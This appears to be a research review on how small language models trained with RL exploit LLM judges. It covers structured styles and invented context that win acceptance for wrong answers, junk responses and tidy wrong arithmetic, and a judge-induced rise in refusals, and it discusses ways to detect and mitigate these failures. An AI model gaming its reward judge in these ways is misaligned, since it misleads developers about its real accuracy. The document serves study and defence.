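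| Qwen3-4B model | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Trained on a mixture of rewards | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |

Across SimpleQA and HotpotQA, reformatting responses with GPT-4o raised the other models' scores by about 7 to 13 points. The HotpotQA-only model gained 10 points on SimpleQA but lost 4 on HotpotQA, and reformatting with GPT-5 lowered its scores slightly on both. Su concludes that the judge gives structured responses higher scores and that the HotpotQA-only model had already learned a style close to the one the judge scores highly.

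The test may overstate the effect of formatting. GPT-4o and GPT-5 have far more factual knowledge than a 4-billion-parameter model, so they may have corrected some answers or added true details despite their instructions. GPT-5's larger gains would fit that explanation. Su doesn't report repeating the reference-match check on the reformatted responses, which would show whether this happened. Even after reformatting, the other models scored well below 31.3%, so headings and bullets were probably only part of what the HotpotQA-only model had learned. Its invented context may also have made its wrong answers more convincing.

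### Why the exploit worked on new questions

The SimpleQA questions were new to the model, but the judge was the same one used to reward it during training. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) found evidence that a learned style carries over to new questions much more readily than a learned wrong answer. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short questions from memory or say "I don't know". When the reward favoured long answers, the models wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

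The specific wrong answers the model learned mostly did not carry over to new questions. In one test, the reward accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions but only 35–36% of those to new questions, as expected by chance. Testing on new questions can therefore expose memorized errors, but it does little to catch an answer style that the judge wrongly rewards on any question.

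Su mentions no search tool, and a starting score of 5% on SimpleQA is plausible for a small model answering from memory. A search agent's answers are graded in much the same way, but the agent has a better way to earn reward, which is to search for the right answer. Searching helps least on the questions the agent almost never gets right.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that a small model trained on mathematics learned to exploit its judge more often when the problems were hard. Their judges also had reference answers. Before this training, they planted junk responses that some judges accept by fine-tuning the model to produce them occasionally. The model learned to exploit one of these responses in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones. Successes were rarer on hard problems, so GRPO gave an accepted junk response about 2.6 times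 the advantage it got on easy ones. Without the planted responses, the model learned no such exploit in three 300-step runs.

### The hidden-anchor audit

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, July 2026) reports a similar failure with a judge that receives no reference answer. A Qwen3-4B model answered grade-school mathematics problems and judged its own answers. It was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. A separate program compared the final answers with the stored solutions. Zhou calls this check a hidden anchor because neither the judge nor the training used it.

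After two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In one of the three training runs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%. The wrong answers that passed were shorter on average after training, not padded, and they looked tidy but contained arithmetic errors.

A control run rewarded exact matches instead of the judge's verdicts and kept everything else the same. The judge's pass rate did not inflate, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. Rewarding the judge's verdicts, rather than the training method, therefore caused the inflation.

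Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, its accuracy before training was 76–88%, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy was only about 9 to 13 points. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, because only a wrong answer can be a false positive. This limit also applies to judges with reference answers. A judge could inflate the score of an agent that is right 10% of the time by up to 90 points, and that of an agent that is right 70% of the time by up to 30.

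Zhou then tried to fix the judge. When told to work out the answer again and reject anything doubtful, the judge still had a false-positive rate of 0.719 on a sample of 128 problems. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing the two cut the rate to 0.012, even though it had the model's answer throughout. Without this step, the judge's own answer tended to shift toward the one it was checking.

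Having the judge commit to its own solution first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. The judge above solved 93% of its problems. On programming tasks, Zhou had judges choose among 16 candidate programs and measured how far the judge's approval exceeded the share that worked. Committing to a solution first cut that gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637.

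These results don't show that the same step would have fixed Su's judge, which had a correct answer to compare against and still accepted wrong responses. The step could also harm search training. On questions that require search, a judge without a search engine would often commit to a wrong answer and might then reject an agent's correct one.

### Checking the rewards from outside

Finding wrong answers that the judge accepted requires a second check, as Moya, Thornley and Lin's proof implies. Su's containment check needed no model and almost no compute. The judge's score was about 3 points below the match rate before training and about 25 points above it at the end. A program that tracked this difference during training could have raised an alarm without a person having to notice the jump.

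The difference may grow only because the policy is writing more correct paraphrases, so the alarm is a reason to read some responses rather than proof of an exploit. In Su's sample, 40 of the 47 accepted responses lacked the reference. A developer who checked three of the 47 at random against their references would have had a 99.8% chance of finding at least one that lacked it.

A stronger judge can also serve as the second check. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with reference answers. The reward came from rules followed by a small judge. GPT-4o graded responses to 1,000 training questions at every checkpoint, but its grades never affected the reward.

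With one judge that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned to check answers, the reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations, but GPT-4o's grades did not rise with it and later fell steeply. The model being trained had learned to submit single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text. Fine-tuning had improved the judge's score on an ordinary accuracy test, yet no such exploit appeared when they used the judge model without fine-tuning. An accuracy test on normal answers can therefore miss weaknesses that training exposes.

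A second judge is less useful if it accepts the same wrong answers as the first. Zhou had models from three families grade the answers and required all three to agree. In one run, this panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. When the panel's verdicts were themselves the training reward, a larger judge outside the panel accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. These judges had no reference answers, and judges that have one may share fewer errors. Still, agreement between judges from different companies is weaker evidence than agreement between a judge and a different kind of check.

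Flat accuracy is stronger evidence against a judge if the same model improves when trained with a reward based on the true answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on mathematics problems, using judges without reference answers. Under one judge, the acceptance rate for a 0.5-billion-parameter model rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while its accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. Under the strongest judge tested, its accuracy stayed flat, but it made no detectable gain with the true reward either, so the flat accuracy alone did not show that the judge was at fault. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained about 5 points with the true reward but made no detectable gain under any judge, which is much better evidence against the judges.

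Accuracy during training can also overstate improvement. Training samples answers at random, and reinforcement learning makes the model's already most likely answer come up more often. In one of Wang's runs, accuracy rose by 13 points in 50 steps on randomly sampled answers, but by only 0.4 points on the model's most likely answers. Testing the model's most likely answers to new questions helps show whether its answers have improved or only become more consistent.

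An audit should also include some rejected answers. One of Yue and Vance's judges, which used a strict threshold and no reference answers, rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Saying "I don't know" earned half the reward. The trained model then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, although it got 94% of those right when the researchers blocked "I don't know". The problem was visible when the results were broken down by type of question, but not in the overall accuracy and refusal rates.

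### Limiting what the judge reads

The headings in Su's case could affect the verdict only because they reached the judge. Many search-agent programs send the judge only the text between the answer tags, but others send more. The evaluation prompt in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (2026) includes the whole response and instructs the judge to extract the final answer, so the judge must ignore any persuasive text around it.

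Extracting a short answer with a program should remove much of the exploit Su describes, but Su doesn't report testing this. The test would be easy to run on saved responses by deleting everything except the final answer and grading them again. Even with extraction, a policy could still move its headings and invented context inside the answer tags.

The program also needs a safe rule for responses with no marked answer. Lyu and colleagues sent the judge the contents of the answer box, or the last 1,000 characters of the response if there was no box. They counted a response as junk only if it had no filled answer box, so every exploit they recorded reached the judge as those last 1,000 characters. Giving 0 to any response without a marked answer would have blocked these exploits, though the policy might still have learned to put the same text in a box.

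A length cap can prevent some of the remaining false positives. The ten-word limit in R1-Searcher++ would leave little room for a heading, an invented context section and an answer. But a cap can't exclude a single symbol, a short list of guesses or a plausible wrong date, and Zhou's false positives became shorter during training.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models learned to write very long replies that a 3-billion-parameter judge preferred. Some also put several possible replies in parentheses, much as a search agent might list several answers. The developers filtered the dialogue better, which prevented some of the simpler exploits, and added a length-based reward, but new exploits appeared. The exploits worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, which had not been used in training. A length cap may work better on short factual answers than on dialogue, which has no single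 correct reply.

### Replacing or patching the judge

After finding the exploit, Su replaced the long SimpleQA prompt with a five-line one. The new prompt has the judge decide whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference and allows a one-word reply. Su also lowered the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, from 0.5 to 0. Su has since trained many more models with different data and prompts and has not seen the exploit again.

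This doesn't show that the new prompt fixed the problem. Only one of the original 16 runs went wrong, and four of the 16 used no question-answering reward, which leaves one failure in 12. If each later run had the same 1-in-12 risk, the chance of no failures would be about 35% for 12 runs and about 4% for 36, but Su doesn't say how many later runs there were. A proper test would repeat the Qwen3-4B run several times with each prompt at the same temperature.

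The short prompt also has drawbacks, since it drops the SimpleQA rules on hedged answers and numerical precision. Because Su uses it for both training and testing, any new exploit would raise both scores again.

Huang and colleagues found that it helped to switch to xVerify-3B-Ia, a judge that gives a verdict without writing any reasoning first. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout training. In a separate test, it had also accepted almost none of the junk answers. Judges that reason before deciding accepted more, perhaps because misleading text in the answer can steer their reasoning.

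Blocking one known exploit at a time is less reliable. Lyu and colleagues repeated four training runs, each with a rule that banned one type of junk response, and the policy exploited another type in all four. In two of the runs, the banned type was the one the policy had exploited first in the original run, and the ban delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps.

They also found a way to predict the first exploit before training. They multiplied how often the starting model produced each type of junk response by how often the judge accepted it. The type with the highest product was exploited first in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right type in only 6 of those runs. A similar test for Su's judge would measure how often the starting model uses headings and context sections, and how often the judge accepts wrong answers written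 that way.

Once a policy has learned an exploit, correcting the judge may not make it recover, because GRPO gets no signal from groups in which every rollout fails under the corrected judge. Resuming from a checkpoint saved before the score jumped is probably safer, since that policy still gives ordinary answers that the corrected judge can compare.
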